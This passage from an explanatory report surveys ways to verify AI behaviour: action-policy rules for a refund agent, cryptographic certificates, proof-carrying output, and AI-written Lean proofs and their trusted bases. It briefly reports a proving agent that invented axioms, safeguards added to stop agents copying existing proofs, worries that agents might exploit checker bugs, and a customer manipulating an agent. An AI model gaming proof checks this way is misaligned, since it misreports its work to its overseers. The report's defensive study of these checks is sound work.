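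Both papers recommend letting the model reason in ordinary text and applying the constraint only to the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues asked six models to join the last letters of four names, and four of the models did clearly better this way than when they had to reason inside a JSON field. One scored 89.9% when reasoning in ordinary text and 77% inside JSON, although its JSON score varied widely between prompts.

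Tighter constraints also helped more. Requiring an answer of exactly four letters, instead of any text in the right field, improved results by up to 17.4%. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) similarly found that a grammar made from the particular schema beat a general JSON grammar, which beat using no grammar.

The shop could therefore generate a new schema for every order, with the amount still owed as the maximum. The agent then could not write 45. But the identity rule depends on what happened earlier in the conversation, and the shop's records may change after the agent writes its message. The shop needs to check those conditions at the moment of the action.

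### Policies on an agent's actions

When an agent calls a tool, the software around the model can intercept the call, test its arguments against a set of rules, and then allow it, refuse it or escalate it to a person. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such rules. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, and a rule makes the agent ask for confirmation if the recipient isn't a verified family member. A rule for the refund agent could look like this:

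```
rule @limit_refund
trigger refund
check exceeds_amount_paid
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, and the enforcement runs only if every condition after "check" is true. A rule can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a different action, or tell the language model to reconsider. The last option is the weakest because the result depends on the model again.

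Suppose the shop enforces its corrected refund rules and also wants a person to approve any refund of £1,000 or more. The agent makes three calls:

| Refund | Paid | Already refunded | Age of order | Customer verified | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £40 | £100 | £0 | 12 days | Yes | Allow |
| £60 | £100 | £60 | 12 days | Yes | Refuse, because refunds would total £120 |
| £1,200 | £1,500 | £0 | 9 days | Yes | Escalate, because the amount needs approval |

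The £60 refund would have passed the shop's original formula, which considered each refund separately. If the only problem were a missing identity check, the software could return that reason to the agent, which could then verify the customer and try again.

The check should take only the refund amount from the agent. It has to read everything else from the shop's own records, because a customer may have convinced the agent that a £100 order cost £500.

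A correct rule can still fail because of timing. If two refund calls for £60 arrive together, and the software checks both before recording either, each will appear to be the first refund on the order. *TrustBound* (2026) addresses this kind of problem with Lean proofs about a service that admits payments from AI agents. To check that the proofs used their assumptions, the checking software removed eight assumptions one at a time, including the assumption that the service records a payment before granting it. Lean rejected all eight altered proofs.

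The agent must also have no other route to the payment system. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes software that issues a certificate for an agent's action only if a set of runtime checks succeeds. This requires a complete record of what the agent did. The paper proves that the record is complete if only the component that carries out actions holds the passwords and keys needed for them. It treats this condition as an assumption about how people install the system, separate from the cryptographic assumptions. Each installation assumption has its own term in the bound on the probability of error.

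### How well action rules work

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a robot arm and drive a car. Without rules, the robot agent carried out many dangerous instructions, including 78.57% of those likely to break something. With rules, it carried out none in any of the ten hazard categories. Its success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking the rules took only milliseconds.

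The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the perfect score shows that rules can stop hazards their writers know about. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model, which saw only some of the examples, better indicate how well rules handle unfamiliar hazards. For the robot, 95.56% of the cases o1's rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. The o1 rules also stopped 87.26% of risky programs and prevented the car from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios.

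False alarms were common even with handwritten rules. In the test on code, the rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers judged 58 of them harmless on closer inspection. A rule's accuracy depends on its conditions, and "contacts an untrusted website" is much harder to test than "exceeds the amount paid". AgentSpec tests for untrusted websites by examining the program's text, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that following the data through the program would be more accurate.

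AgentSpec lets an action go ahead if no rule applies to it. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, refuses every request unless some policy permits it, and a policy that forbids a request overrides any that permit it. Refusing by default protects the shop from actions that nobody anticipated, but it also blocks harmless ones until somebody writes a policy permitting them.

Cedar's policies are simple enough for a solver to analyse. After editing a policy, an engineer can use the solver to find a request that the new version allows and the old one denies. If a typing error had changed the 30-day limit to 300 days, the solver could return a request involving a 31-day-old order. The runtime check would not have revealed this mistake, because it would have enforced the 300-day limit as written.

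Amazon also uses solvers to check what a model writes, in a service called Automated Reasoning checks. The service turns a document such as a returns policy into logical rules, which a person can review. It then translates each of the model's answers into the same logic, and a solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or does neither. If the refund agent tells a customer that a 45-day-old order qualifies, the solver has to satisfy

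age = 45 and age ≤ 30

which is impossible, so the answer contradicts the policy. The solver's part is sound. Language models do the translation, though, and a wrong answer that they silently corrected would pass.

### Certificates of validity

The shop can check a refund because it has the records, but a bank that receives the payment instruction doesn't have them. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes signed records with expiry times and random numbers that prevent reuse. Even these would show the bank only where the instruction came from and that nobody had altered it.

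Under Gabbay's proposal for certificates of validity, the agent would send the bank a proof that the refund satisfies the policy. The main step is to turn the policy into arithmetic, so that a cryptographic proof system can work with it. Each condition becomes an expression that equals zero if the condition is true and is positive if it is false:

| Condition | Expression |
| --- | --- |
| a = b | (a − b)² |
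| P and Q | P + Q |
| P or Q | P × Q |
| P holds for every row of a table | The sum of P over all rows |
| a < b | 0 if true, 1 if false |

Suppose the shop owes the customer £40. The condition that the refund equals the amount due becomes

(refund − due)²

A refund of 40 gives 0 and passes. A refund of 45 gives 5² = 25 and fails.

The shop might add that the money has to go to the account that paid. Writing account and payer for the two account numbers, the policy becomes

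(refund − due)² + (account − payer)²

Squares can't be negative, so the sum is zero only if both parts are zero. Without the squares, a refund that was 5 too high and an account number that was 5 too low would cancel out.

An exception uses multiplication. If a manager can approve a different amount, and approved is 1 when this has happened and 0 otherwise, the condition on the amount becomes

(refund − due)² × (approved − 1)²

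With approval, a refund of 45 gives 25 × 0 = 0 and passes. Without it, the result is 25 × 1 = 25.

This arithmetic can miss errors in proof systems that calculate modulo a prime, as many do. Modulo 17, for example, errors of 1 and 4 would pass because 1² + 4² = 17, which equals 0 modulo 17. Gabbay's version uses ordinary whole numbers and fractions, and Zinc, one of the proof systems Gabbay suggests, is designed for integers. Other systems would need a different encoding.

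A certificate can also cover the steps of a calculation. In Gabbay's example, the claim that 2² = 4 comes with a table containing 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, where each later entry points to the one it builds on. The policy is an expression that equals zero only if every pointer leads to a suitable entry. A table containing only 2² = 4 fails because the earlier steps are missing, even though the answer is right.

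The finished certificate identifies the policy, the action, the public data and the settings of the proof system. It also contains a short proof that some private data exists for which the whole expression equals zero. The bank checks the proof and rejects the refund if the check fails. If the proof system is zero-knowledge, the bank learns nothing else about the order.

Requiring only that "some private data exists" would let a dishonest shop invent an order on which £45 was due. To prevent this, the public data should include a commitment to the shop's records from before the refund, and the policy should require the private data to match it.

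The computation needed to produce a certificate depends on the policy, not the model's size, so it could be far less than a proof of inference requires, but nobody has shown this yet. Gabbay was still developing a practical version in mid-2026 and listed measuring the computation needed for proving as future work. A bug in the program that translates policies into arithmetic would go unnoticed, because the bank would receive a valid proof of the wrong condition.

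### Proof-carrying output

In the approach of Avni and colleagues, proof-carrying output, the proof is an ordinary logical one, and cryptography serves to keep a record for auditors. The process has five steps:

1. An authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule that a program can evaluate from signed inputs and an answer.
2. The AI system returns its answer with a proof that the answer obeys the rule.
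3. An independent validator checks the proof.
4. Before acting on the answer, the user commits to the query, the rule, the answer, the proof, the validator's version and the time. The commitment goes into an append-only ledger, which is a record that people can extend but not change.
5. The user acts on the answer, and reveals the proof only if there is an audit.

The commitment establishes that the check came before the action, so a company can't find a proof after something has gone wrong and pretend that it had one all along. Recording the validator's version also means that if someone discovers a bug in one version, auditors can find the decisions that relied on it.

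Avni and colleagues' versions for tax and driving use the proof assistant Rocq and signal temporal logic. The tax case suits the method because the inputs are documents and multiple-choice answers. For instance, if the rule were a tax of 20% on income above £12,000 and the signed documents showed an income of £30,000, the proof would have to establish that the tax is £3,600. For driving, a rule could require a gap of at least 10 metres throughout a recording of 60 seconds:

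`G[0,60] (gap ≥ 10)`

A program can always settle this, because the recording ends.

The method doesn't check whether the inputs are authentic, so a forged payslip can lead to a valid proof of the wrong tax. Somebody also has to produce the proofs. Avni and colleagues suggest that authorities publish small language models trained on example cases and their proofs. Users wouldn't have to trust these models, because the validator would reject a faulty proof from any source.

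Free-form prose is also outside the scope, but software can check parts of it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) describes a program that examines every number in a model's answer and marks it as verified only if it matches a claim from an authoritative source. The program could verify the 40 in "We sent your refund of £40 yesterday" even if the shop had not sent the refund.

### Models trained to prove their answers

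A self-proving model has to supply the proof for its own output, whereas in proof-carrying output anyone can supply it. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained such models to take two numbers up to 10,000 and find their greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides both.

For 30 and 42 the answer is 6. The proof consists of two more numbers, here 3 and −2, for which

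3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6

The verifier checks this equation and that 6 divides both 30 and 42. Any number that divides 30 and 42 also divides the left side of the equation, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A model that claimed the answer was 3 could never find a proof, because every sum of multiples of 30 and 42 is a multiple of 6. The verifier is deterministic and never accepts a wrong answer.

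Amit and colleagues trained small models with 6.3 million parameters and tested them on 1,000 new pairs of numbers:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, followed by rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

When trained on answers and proofs alone, the model failed to prove 39.7% of its answers, but only 1.2% of its answers were wrong, so most unproved answers were correct. A user who rejected every answer without a proof would never accept a wrong one, but would also discard many correct ones.

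The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, a method for finding common divisors. Models trained on only the first few steps also proved answers that required more steps than they had seen, so they had learned more than how to carry out the steps in their examples.

This was an early demonstration on a problem that any computer can solve instantly, and each new task would have required training a separate model. The theory covers far more problems, since interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory. But somebody still has to write a verifier for each task, and nobody knows how to write one that checks whether medical advice is good.

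Rewarding a language model when a program accepts its work has since become a standard way to train it. Amit and colleagues regard this approach, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, as an implementation of their method. Most of this work doesn't check answers when somebody uses the model, which is what would protect the user. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that researchers have mainly used games between a prover and a verifier for training. Models that write proofs in Lean come closer to checking answers in use, and Amit and colleagues count them as self-proving models for one particular proof system.

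*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores verifiers that are trained models. These could cover tasks for which nobody can write a verifier by hand, but the user would have to trust what the verifier had learned.

### Filtering harm in general

All these checks apply to conditions that somebody has stated exactly. Blocking anything harmful is a broader goal, and *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter outside a language model can achieve it for every such model.

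The refund rules are different because a program can always check them quickly. It only has to compare a few numbers in the shop's records, not judge whether a refund is harmful. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build where it is easy to determine whether an output is harmful. If the records are right and every refund has to pass the check, even a model designed to deceive the filter can't get a total refund of £120 approved on an order of £100.

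That protection covers only the fields that the rules mention. If the refund call includes a free-text note to the customer, the shop controls the amount but has no such guarantee for the note. The shop could instead require the agent to choose from ten fixed sentences and enforce this with constrained decoding.

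## Proving AI-written code correct

The check that stops the refund agent from paying out £120 on a £100 order is a program, and an AI may well have written it. If the program adds up earlier refunds wrongly, it will enforce the wrong limit. The shop can get a much stronger guarantee about this program than about the agent's prose, because engineers can prove that a program meets its specification for every input.

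Code and mathematics both suit formal proof because the claim is usually short enough for a person to read, and a small program can check the proof, however long it is. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, takes one line to state: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote a Lean proof of it in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

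In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers proof writing one of the best applications of language models, because the checker rejects anything they hallucinate and they have to try again. Models have quickly improved at writing proofs. When Claude Code was new, an engineer reported in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that the tool could complete many complex proof steps but needed a human "project manager".

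### The proof-writing loop

Suppose the shop needs a function that calculates how much of an order it can still refund. The finished version might look like this:

```
function remaining(paid, refunds)
  requires sum(refunds) ≤ paid
  ensures  result = paid − sum(refunds) and result ≥ 0

  left := paid
  i := 0
  while i < length(refunds)
    invariant i ≤ length(refunds)
    invariant left = paid − (sum of the first i refunds)
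    left := left − refunds[i]
    i := i + 1
  return left
```

The "requires" line is the precondition and the "ensures" line is the postcondition. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. With £100 paid and refunds of £20 and £30, "left" goes from 100 to 80 to 50. After the first pass, "i" is 1 and "left" is 100 − 20, as the invariant requires.

A model might arrive at this version as follows:

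1. **Specification.** A person approves the "requires" and "ensures" lines and locks them.
2. **Code.** The model writes the function without invariants, and mistakenly writes "while i ≤ length(refunds)".
3. **Attempted proof.** The model submits the function to the checker.
4. **Checker's error.** The checker reports that refunds[i] may lie outside the list. Counting from 0, a list of two refunds has positions 0 and 1, but the loop would also try position 2.
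5. **Repair.** The model changes ≤ to <. The checker now reports that it can't prove the postcondition, so the model adds the two invariants and tries again.

The first error was a bug in the code. By the second error the code was correct, but the proof was incomplete. The checker can't run the loop on every possible list, so it can use only the invariants to prove anything about "left" after the loop.

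The checker then has to confirm that the invariants hold, that the final result is correct, and that the loop stops. Before the loop, i is 0 and left equals paid, so the second invariant holds because the sum of no refunds is 0. If it holds before a pass, it also holds after refunds[i] is subtracted and i is raised by 1. The loop stops only when i is no longer less than the length, and since i can't exceed the length, the two are then equal. At that point left is paid − sum(refunds), which the precondition ensures is not negative. The loop eventually stops because each pass brings i one step closer to the length.

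This argument covers lists of any length. Any code that calls the function has to establish the precondition first.

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) points out that most programmers have never learned the logic behind verification annotations. The language's developers proposed a tool that uses a language model to add them.

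### From person-years to hours

The best-known verified program before language models was seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 435 lines of code per person-year.

Sun and colleagues' CryptoProver, which once relied on invented axioms, later verified curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses. The verification took 11.4 hours, and the recorded language model cost was $466.99.

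The two projects are hard to compare because an operating system and a cryptographic library are different kinds of program. CryptoProver also started with a good deal of material, including contracts for the library's public functions and definitions, arithmetic facts and axioms that it could take as given. A closer comparison is with the library's original developers, who reported that three people spent five months verifying it. They presumably had to work out much of what CryptoProver was given, so even comparing their 15 person-months with its 11.4 hours overstates CryptoProver's advantage.

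The $467 doesn't include the earlier attempt with the invented axioms, which cost $1,452 over 24 runs. Five other proofs from that attempt caused proofs elsewhere in the library to fail. Sun and colleagues traced the invented axioms to long sessions in which the agent kept rereading its growing history. In a fresh session, the same model found and proved correct versions of all 11 properties for $45, so it was capable of doing the work without inventing axioms.

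The later version applies eight automatic checks to the agent's work. One rejects new axioms, and another rechecks every file the agent edited. A third stops the agent from retrieving the human-written proof from the library's version history, because a copied proof would be valid but would not test the agent's ability to write one.

CryptoProver also verified a previously unverified implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher against a specification that people wrote from the published standard. The proof covers the portable version of the code, but not the versions that use special processor instructions for speed.

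### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs that Claude wrote about 123 libraries in a project with the company Theorem. To avoid writing a new specification for each library, the team started from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project. OSS-Fuzz tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program vast numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has a small entry point that passes the input to the library, so someone can try to prove that no input makes the program crash.

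EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and it had to patch some libraries before it could prove anything about them.

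The guarantee covers the 239 entry points when they run in a single thread on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. The proofs don't cover library functions that no entry point calls. A decompression library could return the wrong file every time and still satisfy the property, as long as it never crashed.

Claude worked on the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But compiling the same library for a different processor produces different instructions, which need their own proof. Most servers use x86 processors, whose instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V. The security company Zellic has started on this problem, and *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the company believes is the first published proof to cover a whole Linux process running an x86 program of a common type.

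Other proofs show more than that a program won't crash. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the Arm machine code for Signal's own software. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. Somebody had to define what secrecy means for Signal, because its meaning varies between programs more than the meaning of "never crashes" does.

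### A proof too long to read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, so a person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

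They could do this so quickly because very little of it needed human judgement. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. It states that every zero of this function has real part ½, except the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a guide by pengowray, points out that two files contain the whole claim, while the other 175,185 contain the argument for it.

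The communities checked four things:

1. **The statement is right.** It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it carefully. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described it well before the proof existed, so nobody could have tailored it to fit.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** The communities put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
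4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof. They worked on a file that couldn't run any code, in case the source contained something malicious.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker, nanoda, went through the whole proof in less than 28 minutes, and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. It also reports that all 8,322 Mathlib files the proof used were identical to the official ones, which rules out a subtly altered definition of the zeta function.

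Alpöge's release also proves a generalized hypothesis about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Here the statements were new, so readers had to examine them from scratch. They concern zeros whose real part lies strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* notes that some of these functions also have zeros with real part exactly 0, so a statement with ≤ in place of < would be false. A checker could never have accepted a proof of that version, but it can't detect when a true statement is too weak.

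### The trusted base of a code proof

A mathematical proof depends on its statement, definitions, axioms and checker. Someone who runs a verified program also depends on several other things:

| Part | How it can fail | What reduces the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | It permits bad behaviour | Testing the specification and reading it carefully |
| Definitions and axioms | A false axiom can make any claim provable | Listing every axiom the proof uses |
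| Proof checker or solver | It accepts an invalid proof | Using several checkers, or one with its own proof |
| Model of the program | The proof concerns a copy that behaves differently | Comparing the two on many inputs |
| Compiler | The machine code differs from the source code | Proving the machine code instead |
| Runtime and operating system | They handle memory or files differently than the proof assumes | Testing them, or including them in the proof |
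| Neighbouring code | It passes in data that the precondition rules out | Checking data at the boundary |
| Processor | It departs from its formal description | Comparing the description with real chips |

Lean's checker is a small component called the kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found very few serious bugs in it for years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Some developers worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a difficult proof. Breitner hasn't seen an agent do this without being asked to. Still, Breitner wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement. That proof assumes standard set theory, which most of mathematics relies on. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

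Errors in compiled code can invalidate even proofs in pure mathematics. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in how Lean extracts part of a text. If the part started at an extremely large position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole text. The company used both results to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction in a few lines. Lean lets users accept the result of compiled code as an extra axiom, so the kernel was not at fault, and the axiom appeared when the company listed the proof's dependencies.

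Lean 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to check the Riemann proof, had the bug. But the list of axioms showed that the proof never relied on compiled code in this way, so the bug couldn't have affected it.

A proof may be about a model of a program rather than the program itself, and the model can be wrong. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents model parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, in Lean. Before proving anything about a model, the agents compared it with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, though this testing could miss rare differences. The project also led to 418 bug reports for CPython, of which about 55 concern ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

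The trusted base can also include translation software. The Ethereum Foundation lists it among the things people have to trust in proofs about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic proofs that programs ran correctly. One tool translates SP1's rules from the programming language Rust into Lean, and another translates the description of the RISC-V processor. If either tool changed the meaning of what it translated, the Lean proof would still be valid, but it would be about something other than the original rules or processor description.

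As AI makes proofs easier to produce, people spend more of their time on the definitions and theorem statements. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, writing these took more human effort than the proofs did. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, and the team spent most of its time revising them until an auditor could follow every line.

### Faults outside the proof

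*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Most were at the interface between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions about things like the network or the file system. The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols themselves.

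*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a later test of lean-zip, the compression program from an earlier section, that had a similar result. The programmer kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had it search for vulnerabilities. After more than 105 million fuzzing runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code but two bugs elsewhere.

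The first bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. Computers usually do this arithmetic modulo 2^64, so if a file listed n as 2^64 − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and then tried to read a huge amount of data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. The bug affected every Lean program that handles data this way, verified or not.

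The second bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads the headers of ZIP files. It used the size stated in the header without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part. The theorem that decompression reverses compression was still true, but it covers only files that lean-zip compressed, and an attacker can supply any file.

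Users may not know which parts of a library have been verified. Libcrux, a cryptographic library with formally verified code, produced wrong outputs because of a fault in the layer that gives it access to special processor instructions. In a critical account, Symbolic Software (2026) accepted that the fault was technically in a separate component, but called that description misleading because users got corrupted results either way. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, wrote that Cryspen, which develops libcrux, was revising its documentation to describe its guarantees more precisely. That would help customers who read the documentation, but many developers will see only that the library is described as "verified".

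The proofs are still useful. In all these cases the bugs were concentrated in the parts without proofs, so an engineer who knows which parts those are knows where to test hardest.

### The software that runs AI models

A language model's answer depends on ordinary software, including an operating system, drivers, compilers and an inference engine. A study summarized in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure this software.

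One use of a verified compiler would be to prevent errors in a model's computation, like those caused by the compiler bug that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025. Verified compilers exist for ordinary programs, such as CompCert for C, whose proofs are about eight times as long as the compiler itself. A verified compiler for AI chips would need a more complicated specification, because many ways of speeding up a model change the order of additions and therefore the rounding. Someone would have to decide which of these changes count as errors.

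Proofs can also help protect a model's weights from theft. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, proposes buildings designed to withstand the most capable state attackers. The design would divide the computer system into strictly separated parts and connect some of them through data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Formally verified protocols would control what passes between the parts. The design can't seal the model off completely, because customers still have to send prompts and receive answers. The protocol that handles this traffic can be far smaller than the software on either side, which makes it a good target for proof.

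Proofs about machine code could also complement attestation, which identifies a program but doesn't show that it is correct. If engineers had proved a property of exactly the bytes that the processor hashed, the hospital could use a matching hash to confirm that the program handling its patients' records had that property. Every update would change the hash and require a new proof, which would be impractical if each proof took years but might be feasible if it took a few hours.

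## Why a system that meets its specification can still misbehave

Engineers can prove what a program does because somebody has defined the effect of every instruction. Nobody has a comparable description of a patient's body, a freeway or the people who write to a shop. These are open environments, meaning no one can list all their possible states and inputs in advance. Some misbehaviour there comes from a missing requirement, like the one that let a database discard its values. But even a system with a complete specification and a valid proof can misbehave if its surroundings differ from what the designers assumed.

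### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, a framework for this problem. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, as long as the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches a correct limit as the computer runs longer.

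The world model makes it possible to specify outcomes as well as outputs. The hospital can check that a dose is below the listed maximum without a model of the body, but to limit how much of the drug builds up in a patient, it needs to model how the body eliminates the drug.

Suppose a patient takes 40 mg every day, and more than 100 mg in the body at once is dangerous. If a is the amount in the body just after a dose, and e is the share that the body eliminates before the next one, the amount after the next dose is

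(1 − e)a + 40

In the hospital's world model, every patient eliminates between 40% and 60% of the drug a day, so at most 0.6a remains. If a is at most 100, the next amount is at most

0.6 × 100 + 40 = 100

The first dose brings the amount to 40, so it can never exceed 100, however long the treatment lasts.

A patient with failing kidneys might eliminate only 20% a day. The amounts after the first four doses would then be 40, 72, 97.6 and about 118 mg. The proof is correct and the patient took the specified doses, but the fourth dose is dangerous.

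Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people can't inspect | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | A standard set of tests |
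| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalize | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | Logic in which neural networks recognize some of the concepts | An automated search for failures that uses only outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that an AI wrote and people audited | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
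| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures are most likely |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

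They consider only the top three verifier levels strong enough for a high-assurance guarantee. One system can combine levels, for instance by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker model of the people around it. If pharmacologists had audited the hospital's model, it would be at about level 3, and they would probably have asked about kidneys.

### How an imperfect world model limits the guarantee

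Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million when the world model is right, and the model is wrong in one case in a hundred. Nothing is proved about those cases, so the safe assumption is that they all end in harm. The total probability of harm is then at most

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.010001

or about one in a hundred. Strengthening the proof to one in a billion would barely change this figure, but halving the chance that the model is wrong would halve it.

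The limit is pessimistic, because a wrong model often does no harm. If only one wrong case in twenty led to harm, the total would be about one in 2,000. But someone would have to estimate that proportion without help from the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for a series of decisions. If the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a system with a proof meets its specification throughout with probability at least

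(1 − ε)^n

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. Even if ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees a probability of only about 96.5% for the hour. A 99.9% guarantee would require an ε of about one in 36 million.

Such a small figure is hard to establish. By the rule for clean tests in an earlier section, showing that a world model is wrong in fewer than one case in a million takes about three million cases without an error. Testing the whole system to the same standard would take just as many. But experts can inspect a world model's assumptions one by one, and several AI systems can share the model, so the work doesn't have to be repeated for each one.

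The cases must also be ones that the system will meet. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a delivery robot compares 1,000 routes. Its model correctly predicts that 990 of them take at least ten minutes, but misses an obstacle on each of the other ten and predicts that they take five. The model is wrong about 1% of the routes, yet a robot that picks the route with the shortest predicted time will always choose a blocked one.

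### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification ruled out certain bugs in the program, but not a defective transistor or a failed landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

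Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model because they involve human bodies and minds. Predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would mean simulating a body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation of the body would also need accurate starting data. When Google researchers mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

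Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that anyone who offers a formal guarantee still has to show that the world model matches reality, so the guarantee only moves the problem to the model. Hatfield-Dodds would rather see researchers study the threats directly. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich went further and argued that safety in an open world can't be proved at all, because a proof would require a perfect measure of one's own uncertainty.

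Nora Ammann, one of the framework's authors, replied to all three in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The main reply is that a world model has to be sound but not exact. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. Researchers call this conservative over-approximation, because the model allows for everything that could happen and some things that couldn't. The hospital's range of 40–60% works this way, since nobody needs to know a particular patient's exact rate as long as it is within the range.

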